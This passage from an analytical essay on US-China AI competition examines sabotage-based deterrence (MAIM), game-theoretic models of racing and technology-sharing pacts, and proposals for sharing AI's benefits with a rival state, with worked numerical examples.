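If easy targets raise the value of attacking, A, to 85, the state waits only if it thinks the leader's chance of gaining a decisive advantage, q, is 0.15 or less. If better protection cuts A to 40, it waits until q passes 0.6. MAIM therefore works only if fear of sabotage keeps the leader from racing, so that q stays low. Resilience can work at a higher q, but it may also raise q by making racing safer for the leader.

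Resilience seems the better strategy while China is only months behind and its nuclear forces are intact, because it does not depend on anyone judging correctly when to attack. The transition would be the most dangerous period, because protecting a whole industry takes years and a rival that expected to lose its chance of successful sabotage might act while it still could.

### The premises that carry the argument

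Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three premises and gives each a rough probability, on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

- China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone (70 percent).
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

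Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will accurately describe events. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks successfully and the United States presses on anyway. That outcome is the most likely to end in a major war, and it is about two thirds as likely as the one MAIM's supporters hope for.

The premise that China expects to lose its power matters most, since the rest of the argument depends on it. If that premise had a 30 percent chance of being true, the total would fall to 11 percent. Delaney doubts it mainly because a nuclear arsenal is hard to overcome. But Delaney also counts China as having lost its power if it stops being a great power, which could happen with its arsenal intact and the Communist Party still in charge.

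The probability that China attacks also depends on what it expects the United States to do. China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation. If the United States expected to back down, it might decide not to race, or might race only in secret. The 25 percent figure is therefore a weak forecast, though it is useful for seeing where the argument could fail.

### Models and exercises

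*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma in which both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each chooses sabotage.

Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 10 if both hold back and 6 if both commit sabotage. If only one does, it gets 12 and its victim gets 4. Each country then gains 2 by committing sabotage, whether or not its rival does. So both do, and they get 6 each instead of the 10 they would have had by holding back.

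If two countries expect to face the same choice repeatedly, the threat of future punishment can make cooperation worthwhile. With these numbers, permanent sabotage would be enough punishment if each round had at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Root nevertheless finds that repetition makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. A breakthrough that could end the contest generally weakens the threat of later punishment, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

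Root's final version adds dangers that both countries share, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to terrorists. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. In the invented example, if a shared danger cut the payoff for sabotaging a peaceful rival from 12 to 9, holding back would become the better choice against that rival. Shared benefits could have the same effect by raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 10 to 13. Either change would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which a country does better to hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same.

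Models like this show which assumptions lead to sabotage, but not whether those assumptions are true. An earlier RAND model has each country weigh the advantage of reaching superintelligence first against the risks of going faster, so its results also depend on what governments believe about both.

Exercises give a little evidence about how people behave under such pressure. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, teams play governments and technology companies. Governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on a scenario involving a Chinese push for advanced AI. Those who believed arriving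 first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Players in these exercises risk nothing by ordering a strike, so they probably do it more readily than real leaders would. The RAND result is more informative because it concerns the reasoning behind the advice. It suggests that people who expect a decisive advantage may also want to remove the procedures that would catch a mistake.

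### What MAIM offers the second-place state

If MAIM worked, the second-place state would gain time and some control over how fast the leader could move. It would keep its independence without trusting the leader's good intentions. But the threat of sabotage would not by itself give that state better medicines, faster growth or access to the leader's models. A government that accepted the arrangement would still have to watch its rival constantly and pay for the means to attack.

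*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests in its conclusion that states might eventually let automated AI research go ahead slowly, supervised by several countries, with a low tolerance for risk and "negotiated benefit-sharing". Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to cooperation, since the threat of sabotage could push reluctant states into agreements that leave both sides better off. MAIM might therefore make sharing possible later, but the threat of sabotage has to keep the peace until then.

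The threat of sabotage could also make an offer of sharing more believable. As long as the second-place state can disrupt the leader's AI, it can punish a broken promise, which gives the leader a selfish reason to keep its word. The second-place state would lose that power if the leader gained a decisive advantage. It would therefore do best to bargain early, and to ask for benefits that would still be worth having once it could no longer threaten sabotage.

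## What a leading power can share, and how each kind changes the rival's position

If a leading power stopped sharing the benefits of AI, its rival would immediately lose access to AI models running in the leader's data centres. It would keep any chips already delivered and any training methods its engineers had learned. A rival that distrusts the leader should therefore prefer benefits it can keep. Many of these would also help it build weapons or overtake the leader, which makes the leader reluctant to offer them.

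### What each benefit is worth to a rival

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what can be shared into three groups: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. The paper was written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, mostly with poorer countries in mind. More specific categories are more useful when the recipient is a rival.

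| Benefit | What the rival gains | Can the leader cut it off? | Military value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Whatever it chooses to buy | Future payments only, unless the money sits in the leader's banks | Indirect, possibly large |
| Finished goods, such as medicines | Better health, cheaper energy | Future deliveries only | Usually small |
| Access to models on the leader's servers | More productive companies and laboratories | At once | Moderate, since the leader can watch and filter use |
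| Rented computing power | Capacity to run or train its own models | At once | Large if it can train models |
| AI chips | The same capacity on its own soil | Future deliveries only | Large |
| Technical knowledge | Better models from the chips it already has | No | Large |
| Shares in AI companies | Profits and perhaps votes | Yes, by seizing the shares or changing the law | Small, apart from the income |

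Money is the most flexible benefit, as Dennis and colleagues note, and a government could spend it on hospitals or on missile submarines. But a recipient that keeps the money abroad could lose access to it. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and China holds large reserves in dollars. Large gifts to a rival would also be unpopular with the leading power's voters. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid, and most of that aid goes to countries that voters do not regard as a threat.

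Finished goods are easier to defend politically and harder to turn into weapons. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, includes new cures, renewable energy technology and disaster forecasting in a long list of possible offers. The rival might get many of these through ordinary trade anyway, in which case promising them would add little. The essay also lists defensive technology. Satellites that warn of a missile launch would help a rival protect its deterrent, which would raise D, what the rival gets if the leader breaks its promises. A missile shield would be more awkward to share, because it would protect the rival from retaliation after a strike of its own as well as from a first strike.

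A leader that shares access to its models could offer a system one to three generations old, or a narrow one built for medicine or supply chains. It could also limit the speed, block dangerous requests and monitor what users do. These options make model access attractive to the leader, but a suspicious rival would find it unattractive because its companies would be revealing their work to a foreign power that could cut off their access. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if the leader withdraws them, in which case the offer would have lowered D.

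Old models would also be of little use to China at present. Its developers are only months behind American ones, so an American system two generations old would probably be no better than what they already have. The offer would become valuable only if the gap grew much wider.

A leading power can share computing power by giving other states cloud access or by selling them chips. A cloud company can later reduce or withdraw access to its machines, but it cannot recall chips it has sold. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests letting other states run existing models but not train new ones, or selling them chips that permit only certain kinds of training. Dennis and colleagues think such built-in controls need much more research before anyone can rely on them.

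They also point out that AI resources depend on one another. Thousands of chips are of little use to a country without engineers, data and reliable electricity. China has all of these and mainly lacks the best chips. A shipment of chips that would achieve little in a poor country could therefore make a large difference in China, and so could a description of a better training method.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. Power-sharing might mean handing over military technology or giving another government a vote on how to develop and use the most advanced models. The author suspects that ordinary benefits would not persuade China to stop its own most advanced work, because the United States could later break the agreement and leave China with little in return. But sharing power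 can also make a race worse. In some formal models, a rival brought closer to the leader competes harder because it has a better chance of winning.

### Rewards that last only as long as the peace

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sets "reassure and reward" beside two approaches based on denial and punishment, which he calls "protect and preempt" and "threaten and respond". Protection can include destroying the attacker's weapons first. Mueller thinks strategists are wrong to treat rewards as separate from deterrence, as they usually do, because a government deciding whether to attack compares the attack with what it expects if it doesn't attack, as Japan's did in 1941.

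His examples of rewards include joint AI development by American and Chinese companies. He suggests that even an international AI project without China might reassure Beijing a little, if America's allies seemed likely to restrain the project.

He thinks rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. The earlier numerical example shows why. With q at 0.5, the second-place state needed to see at least a one-in-three chance that the leader would keep its word. Suppose the leader now hands over an unconditional gift worth 30. The second-place state has the extra 30 whether it waits or attacks, so it needs just as much trust as before to choose waiting.

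Suppose instead that the leader provides benefits worth 30 over time and stops if the second-place state attacks. Attacking is still worth 70, but N rises from 100 to 130 and S from 120 to 150, so the required chance falls to about 7 percent. The benefits help less when the second-place state expects to lose the race. At q = 0.9, the required chance falls only from 56 percent to 42 percent, because most of the value of waiting then depends on a leader that would be strong enough to stop providing them.

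A continuing reward also lets the leader punish small violations by withholding one delivery without ending the agreement. The recipient, however, may see this as blackmail. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main dangers of benefit sharing, and a great power is likely to resent depending on a rival for regular deliveries.

Mueller is cautious about using rewards on China and expects them to be more promising with other countries, at least in the near term, because the United States and China distrust each other deeply and reputations change slowly. People who already suspect American motives will find words or actions that confirm their suspicions, and they will believe the actions over the words. He also warns that the approaches can conflict, because a country cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible while also leaving it vulnerable in order to reassure a rival.

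### Whom the main proposals would include

Few of the published plans for sharing AI's benefits were designed to keep a second-place state from going to war. The best known is about companies. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI developers promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, and that they do so before they have a serious prospect of earning them. The share would rise in steps, as with income tax:

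| Slice of a company's profits, as a share of world output | Portion the company would give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $120 billion. For an example set in 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues assume that one company earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion, in 2010 dollars. The company would owe about $488 billion a year.

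The money is meant for humanity in general, and O'Keefe and colleagues hope that sending it across borders would make the competition between countries for AI's benefits less hostile. They do not say how much any country should get. If everyone received an equal amount, China, with 17 percent of the world's population today, would get about $83 billion. That is well under 1 percent of its current GDP, and would be an even smaller share of a larger economy in 2060. The payments would also begin only after the company had become enormously rich, and by then a rival that feared American domination would already have had to decide whether to attack.

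The clause would bind companies, but the rival worries mainly about the American government. OpenAI began with a related arrangement that capped investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for a non-profit. It dropped the cap in 2025, when it needed to attract more investment. A rival could reasonably wonder how long a more generous promise would last.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that a group of states regulate their most advanced AI for safety, share its benefits, and stop outsiders from obtaining dangerous systems. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they account for more than 90 percent of the value of the supply chain for advanced chips. The benefits would go especially to members in the Global South, as compensation for accepting the rules. Those members could choose among cheaper access to models, computing capacity, training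 for local experts, and cash. The plan is loosely based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

Chips for Peace would be open to most states willing to follow its rules, and O'Keefe leaves open whether they would have to be democracies. If China stayed out, the members would try to deny it chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the most capable models. That would lower N (what China gets if nobody gains a decisive advantage) and make waiting less attractive. The plan could therefore benefit dozens of countries and still increase the danger of war with China, the country most able to start one. O'Keefe accepts that China might have to be admitted if it succeeded in making its own advanced chips, since withholding them would then be much less of a threat. He also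 warns that a member might collect chips and models and then leave, which is much more worrying if the member is a great power.

One short passage in the GovAI paper comes closest to addressing the position of a second-place state. It suggests that if the United States became extremely dominant, it might offer competitors restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. The paper adds that this would be harder, politically and for security, than other kinds of sharing. Timing is also a problem, because a state that feared American dominance would want the reassurance before the United States became dominant. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Oxford, again concentrates on countries that might otherwise be left out of AI's benefits altogether.

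The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more ordinary companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and sell shares to investors everywhere. Foreign governments, including strategic rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell.

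The sums could be far larger than under the Windfall Clause. A 20 percent stake in the imaginary company of 2060 would entitle China to $1 trillion of annual profit before taxes, about twelve times its equal share of the donations. But China would have to pay for the shares, and the price would already reflect some of the expected profits.

Owning a share of the profits would not necessarily bring much control. Bostrom gives an example with three kinds of shares, carrying one, ten and a thousand votes, and suggests reserving the more powerful kinds for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. If a company had 1,000 one-vote shares and ten thousand-vote shares, an investor with 200 one-vote shares would be entitled to almost 20 percent of the profits but have less than 2 percent of the votes.

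Under this model, members of a rival's political and business elite could invest personally, and their private fortunes might influence whether the rival attacks more than cheap medicines for the whole population would. However, China restricts how much money its citizens can move abroad, and the United States can block foreign investments on national security grounds. A leader as dominant as Xi Jinping may also care much more about staying in power than about owning shares.

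Bostrom does not expect shareholding to make China abandon its own projects. Even if China trusted the United States to respect its property, it would have to worry that Washington would stop the company from selling it the best systems. China could then hold valuable shares in a technology it was not allowed to use. Bostrom thinks, probably correctly, that investment might slightly reduce the urgency or scale of a rival's efforts, and that it could do more if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

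### Whether a rival cares more about wealth or rank

A government might turn down a deal that would make it richer because the deal would make its rival richer still. Scholars call this the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco, quoted by the political scientist Lieshout, argued in 1988 that states will refuse to cooperate if they think their partners are gaining more, even if they must give up "large absolute gains". A trading partner may later become an enemy, and more wealth would let it buy more weapons.

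Suppose that a second-place state would gain 8 from AI by running its own programme, while the leader gained 20. Under a proposed deal, the second-place state gives up its most advanced work, both countries avoid an expensive race, and they gain 15 and 35. The second-place state is better off by 7, but the gap between them has grown from 12 to 20. If it values each outcome at its own gain minus k times the gap, it accepts when

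**15 − 20k > 8 − 12k**

This is true if k is less than 0.875. A state that cares about rank more than that will refuse.

The leader can solve this problem by sharing more. If it passed on another 4, the gains would be 19 and 31, and the gap would be 12 again. The second-place state would then accept the deal if it cared about wealth at all, no matter how much it cared about rank. The leader would still be 11 better off than without a deal. Agreement is impossible only if both governments care about nothing but rank, because then one can improve its position only by worsening the other's.

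The objection is also much weaker against gifts than against exchanges. If the leading power is going to become rich anyway, every dollar it gives away narrows the gap, so even a state that cares above all about rank has reason to take the money. Opposition is then likely to come from the leading power's own politicians.

The number of competing countries also matters. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that concern for relative gains can seriously hinder cooperation between two states but matters much less as others join. A state that rejects a profitable deal with one rival falls behind all the countries that accept similar deals. The AI race is close to the two-state case, where cooperation is harder. But if the United States shared widely with India, Japan and Europe, China would lose ground to them as well if it refused a similar deal.

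States may care about rank for practical reasons. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, built a model in which states want only to be well off. They still act as if they cared about rank when war would bring so few losses that a state which gets ahead can use its gains to attack, and cooperation then collapses. When war would bring heavy losses, a richer neighbour is less of a threat, and the same states can cooperate.

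On this view, k depends on the military situation. A second-place state can tolerate the leader growing richer if its own nuclear arsenal is secure, but not if it fears losing that arsenal. Shared wealth would therefore be most welcome when the danger of a preventive attack was already low. A leader that wants its offers to influence its rival has a reason not to threaten the rival's deterrent.

Some disputes remain about relative gains, whatever the states' motives. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post on this debate, gives the example of a dispute between India and China in which a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. AI could greatly increase the supply of medicines and electricity, but it cannot let two rivals both control Taiwan. Bostrom similarly accepts that many people want to rank above others, a wish that making everyone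 richer cannot satisfy.

### What governments share in practice

The United States uses access to AI mainly to attract partners and hold back China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged the administration to keep some form of tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India and Poland, and to use chips as leverage in deals with undecided countries. In July CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called for stricter export controls alongside secure data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The terms offered to the Gulf states share benefits with them but also require them to drop comparable Chinese technology, which is meant to weaken China's position.

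China does get some American chips. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 was a generation older than Nvidia's best chips. In AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the former Commerce Department adviser Alasdair Phillips-Robins argues that rules should keep America's total computing power ahead rather than concentrate on keeping Chinese chips a generation behind. A buyer can at least partly make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

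American companies are stricter about their models. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, China was among the countries where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main services. The Chinese government would have been unlikely to let them operate freely anyway, because it requires approval for public AI services. This is a rather odd arrangement for deterrence, because the United States sells its rival chips, which it cannot take back, while its companies withhold access to models, which they could cut off at any time. One good reason for caution about models is that Chinese developers have used their outputs to copy them.

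China has shared its own models more freely. An open-weight release such as GLM-5.2 is almost impossible to take back, and people in the United States can use it too. China also names shared benefits as a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative and offers poorer countries help with infrastructure. O'Keefe expects that American offers will have to compete with Chinese ones that come with fewer conditions.

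In October 2026, China drafted its own export controls on AI technologies. If Chinese companies later kept their best models within China, the United States would lose one of its clearest ways to judge how close China's AI was to its own.

The United States and China have discussed AI, though earlier meetings dealt more with its dangers than its benefits. At their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Mueller recommends looking for uses of AI that would help both countries, which might make the present situation slightly more acceptable to each. There is a small precedent in space, where the United States gives China tracking data to help prevent satellite collisions,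 because the debris would endanger American satellites too.

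## Why sharing technology can hold where payments fail

Stafford and Trager (2022) argue in *The IAEA Solution* that a promise to keep sharing technology can be believable when a promise to keep paying is not, because a leader cannot take back a technique once its rival has learned it. That is also a good reason to be careful about sharing. Their preliminary working paper models a deal loosely based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the second-place state (the "laggard") gives up the race for the most powerful AI and receives less advanced technology in return.

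### The race and the pact

Two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown point, one more discovery brings a breakthrough that ends the race. In every later period, the state that made the breakthrough gains a prize and the other suffers a loss. The states split the benefit of any ordinary discovery they both have, and a state that has one to itself keeps the whole benefit. These benefits recur every period, even after the race ends.

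Under the pact, the leader continues its research and the laggard stops. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing and never cooperate again.

The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology for free, and fewer accidents happen because only one state is doing research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that consolidation among companies can make everyone better off in some circumstances.

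### A worked example

Stafford and Trager's main example uses these values:

- Research costs a state 1 per period and gives it a 40 percent chance of a discovery.
- Each discovery by the leader has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough.
- Each state's research causes accidents that cost both states 0.25 per period on average.
- A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, or 0.45 to each state if both have it.
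- After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.
- A payoff in the next period counts for 95 percent as much as the same payoff now.

With that discount, receiving 1 every period for ever, starting next period, is worth 19 today. The loser's permanent loss is therefore worth −76, and a half share in one discovery is worth 8.55.

The laggard's payoff is set to zero for the case where all research stops and it keeps what it already knows. Under the pact, the leader has a 4 percent chance of making the breakthrough each period, and this risk lowers the laggard's payoff by an average of 3.04 per period. The leader also has a 36 percent chance of making an ordinary discovery, after which the laggard receives an older one. This sharing raises the laggard's payoff by an average of 3.08 per period, while accidents lower it by 0.25. The laggard therefore loses 0.21 per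 period until the race ends, which gives the pact a present value of about −2.4 for the laggard.

Racing may be better or worse than that, depending on the gap. Solving the model gives the values below. The leader's values are for the moment just after an ordinary discovery, when the leader is most tempted to stop sharing.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard keeps the pact | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader stops sharing | Result |
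|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | Leader defects |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. When the gap is three or more discoveries, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it prefers not to share. Both states prefer the pact only when the gap is two, and the leader's preference is slight. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

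A laggard far enough behind would stop racing even without a deal if ordinary discoveries were worth much less. If they were worth much more, at least one state would want to race, whatever the gap between the states.

The pact can require high stakes. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's loss from 4 to 1, the laggard is willing to cooperate at any gap, but the leader refuses at every gap. The leader shares because it fears losing a race, and the smaller loss makes it much less afraid.

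### Why payments can unravel

If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race but shares no technology, the gap between them grows with every discovery. Once the laggard is so far behind that it would give up anyway, say by five discoveries, the leader has no reason to keep paying it.

Suppose that discoveries are almost certain in each period and that payments fall due at the end. A laggard that is four steps behind knows it will be five behind by the time the payment is due, so it expects nothing and starts racing. When the gap is three, the leader therefore expects a race to begin shortly whether or not it pays, so it stops paying then. The same reasoning applies at a gap of two, and the deal fails before it starts. A single large payment at the beginning also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race.

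Sharing avoids this because the gap never grows. The laggard stays close enough to threaten a race, so the leader still has a reason to share. Stafford and Trager find that sharing is most likely to work where payments fail if ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off.

In the worked example, however, payments would do better than sharing at a gap of three or more. A laggard that was very far behind would gain 2.17 per period from research, after costs. That research would lower the leader's payoff by 3.67, because it would make the leader's exclusive discoveries less valuable and cause accidents. Both would therefore be better off if the leader paid the laggard 3 per period to stop. The leader would also have less reason to cheat, because it would gain only 3 by withholding a payment, compared with 8.55 by withholding a discovery. Stafford and Trager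 likewise find some cases in which only payments work.

Schwarz and Sonin's *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments* reaches a related conclusion about a state that demands concessions by threatening war. A continuous stream of transfers can keep the peace even though neither side can make binding commitments, and it works better than a lump sum. This depends on the recipient still being able to do harm if the transfers stop. Sharing technology directly preserves that ability, while payments work only if the laggard would have it anyway.

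### Whether the laggard could really start again

In the model, a laggard that has done no research for years can resume at full speed, but in practice its best researchers might have moved abroad and its equipment might be out of date. The pact could therefore leave the laggard's threat to resume research too weak to keep the leader sharing. If the break cut the laggard's chance of a discovery from 40 to 20 percent per period, the leader in the example would do better to stop sharing, whatever the size of the gap.

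Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement might let the laggard work in related areas, and that even a little cheating could help by making laggards more willing to join. China would probably need some leeway like this, because a pact that required it to close its leading AI laboratories would leave it relying on a threat that weakened every year.

The pact also works only if the breakthrough is fairly distant. In the example, the leader takes 25 periods on average to reach it. If three in ten discoveries led to the breakthrough, instead of one in ten, the average wait would fall to about eight periods. No gap would then satisfy both states, because the laggard would have too little time to benefit from what it received. Governments that expect superintelligence within a few years are therefore poor candidates for this kind of deal, unless they also agree to slow down.

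Handing over a discovery may be harder than the model implies. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology. He writes that the United States shared basic methods with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, withheld complex ones from China in the 1990s, but shared complex ones with Russia from 1994 to 2007. A method for training AI may be similarly hard to pass on without long cooperation between engineers, and that cooperation would give each side more chances to spy on the other.

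### Adding the option to attack

The pact gives the laggard nothing once the breakthrough arrives. The leader does not share its last discovery, the laggard bears its loss permanently, and neither state can act again. The laggard accepts this because its only alternative is a race it would probably lose. Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to later work, but their numbers give some idea of what an attack would change.

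Suppose the laggard could launch an attack that permanently ended AI research on both sides, leaving each state with what it already knew. The pact is worth −2.4 to the laggard, so it would rather attack if the attack cost less than 2.4. For comparison, research costs 1 per period. An attack that only delayed the leader would be less tempting.

A larger penalty for the attacker could make the pact stronger. If the penalty were 5, the laggard would not attack a leader that was sharing. But if the leader stopped sharing at a gap of three, the gap would widen to four and racing would be worth about −10 to the laggard, so it would attack. A leader that expected this would keep sharing even at gaps where the threat of a race alone would not be enough to make it share. Sabotage therefore supports the pact only if the penalty is large enough to deter an attack on a leader that keeps sharing, but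 small enough that the laggard would still attack if the leader stopped.

Raising the stakes looks much more dangerous once the laggard can attack, because the fear of defeat that keeps the leader sharing also gives the laggard a reason to attack. If the permanent loss doubled from 4 to 8 per period, the pact without an attack option would still work at a gap of three. But it would be worth −37 to the laggard, which would prefer any attack that lost it less than 37.

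The model gives both states the same loss from defeat, but real states might face different ones. Suppose the leader would still lose 4 per period if defeated but the laggard would lose only 1, perhaps because it had a secure nuclear arsenal. The pact would then be worth 23.5 to the laggard, so it would have no reason to attack, and both states would cooperate at a gap of one or two. In the condition for peace, the laggard's smaller loss corresponds to a higher D, which is what the second-place state gets if the leader breaks its promises. Sharing technology works best alongside protection like a secure arsenal, because older discoveries alone do little for a state that expects to lose its independence.

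### Concessions for not building a bomb

The political scientist William Spaniel models a similar bargain over nuclear weapons in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019). In his model, one state could build a bomb, and a rival could offer it concessions in exchange for not building one.

Suppose the two states are dividing 100. The potential builder gets 30 without a bomb and would get 50 with one, but the programme would use up 12, leaving it 38. If the rival offers it 40, both do better than if it builds, because neither wastes 12 on weapons. The rival has to continue the concession, because the potential builder could start building as soon as the concession stopped.

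If the programme cost 25, building would be worth less than the 30 the state already had, and the rival would not need to offer anything. If it cost only 1, the state would want at least 49. A rival that expected to get 55 from a preventive war would then threaten war instead, and the state would probably give up its programme for nothing. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, points out the odd result that a state can gain more from a bomb that is fairly expensive to build than from a cheap one. It gives Libya, South Korea and Australia as examples of successful deals.

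These deals have the same weakness as payments in the AI race. Spaniel (2016) explains in *Bargaining Over the Bomb* that they can fail if the potential builder expects to lose the ability to build later, because its rival will then stop making concessions. A large enough lead in AI could take away that ability without anyone destroying a laboratory.

In Spaniel's model, though, the state offering concessions may attack to stop the other from building weapons, whereas a leader in AI offers benefits to a state that may attack the leader. Spaniel's results are therefore good evidence that continuing concessions can discourage a rival's programme, but weaker evidence that concessions can stop the recipient from starting a war.

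### What each side knows

A state needs some idea of how far ahead or behind it is to judge whether a pact is worth keeping, but Stafford and Trager find that a pact can sometimes hold without complete information. Even if the laggard can do research in secret, the pact can hold when winning is unlikely enough or accidents are harmful enough, partly because an accident would expose the cheating.

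If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead hand over one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. This arrangement is more fragile because a leader that makes no discoveries for a while may run out of older ones to share, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

Information can also make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that can each gain speed by spending less on safety. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on a number m, which measures how decisive a small lead is:

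**Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))**

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's chance of winning is 55 percent if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20. A higher m usually makes the race riskier, because giving up a little safety then raises the chance of winning by much more.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they can relax if they are far apart but have a stronger reason to cut corners if they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, making both capabilities public lowers the risk when m is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6, compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability.

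Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Sputnik is a clearer example of the danger of openness in a close race. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in public view in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later. Both examples fit the model, but they don't test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

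China would learn more about American progress from regular handovers, and the United States would learn more about China's from inspections. Stafford and Trager argue that models of a one-off race miss an important benefit of this information, because states can punish cheating only if they notice it. The same knowledge could still do harm if the pact collapsed, because two states that knew they were close would then be racing each other.

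Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, consider a different kind of restraint, in which the leader slows down or pauses instead of sharing. They model two companies that face a risk of disaster whenever AI gets ahead of safety research. Both companies race if the risk is low, each has a selfish reason to hold back if it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

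*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a simple model in which the most stable agreement is the one where defecting first raises a state's chance of winning the least. Stafford and Trager's pact does fairly well by this standard if each side notices a breach quickly, because a leader that cheats then gains only one discovery before the race restarts. Either side would gain much more from months of undetected research.

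### How people behave in a laboratory race

Models assume that states calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) gives some evidence about what people do instead. The experiment paired volunteers online, and each played a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

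In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, or the two players split it if they were tied.

Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a player who always chose unsafe development, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. It was proportionately lower for players who chose it less often, so a player in the 60 percent group who chose it half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

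Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In their main analysis, the opponent's last choice was the best predictor of what a player did next. For a player who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe.

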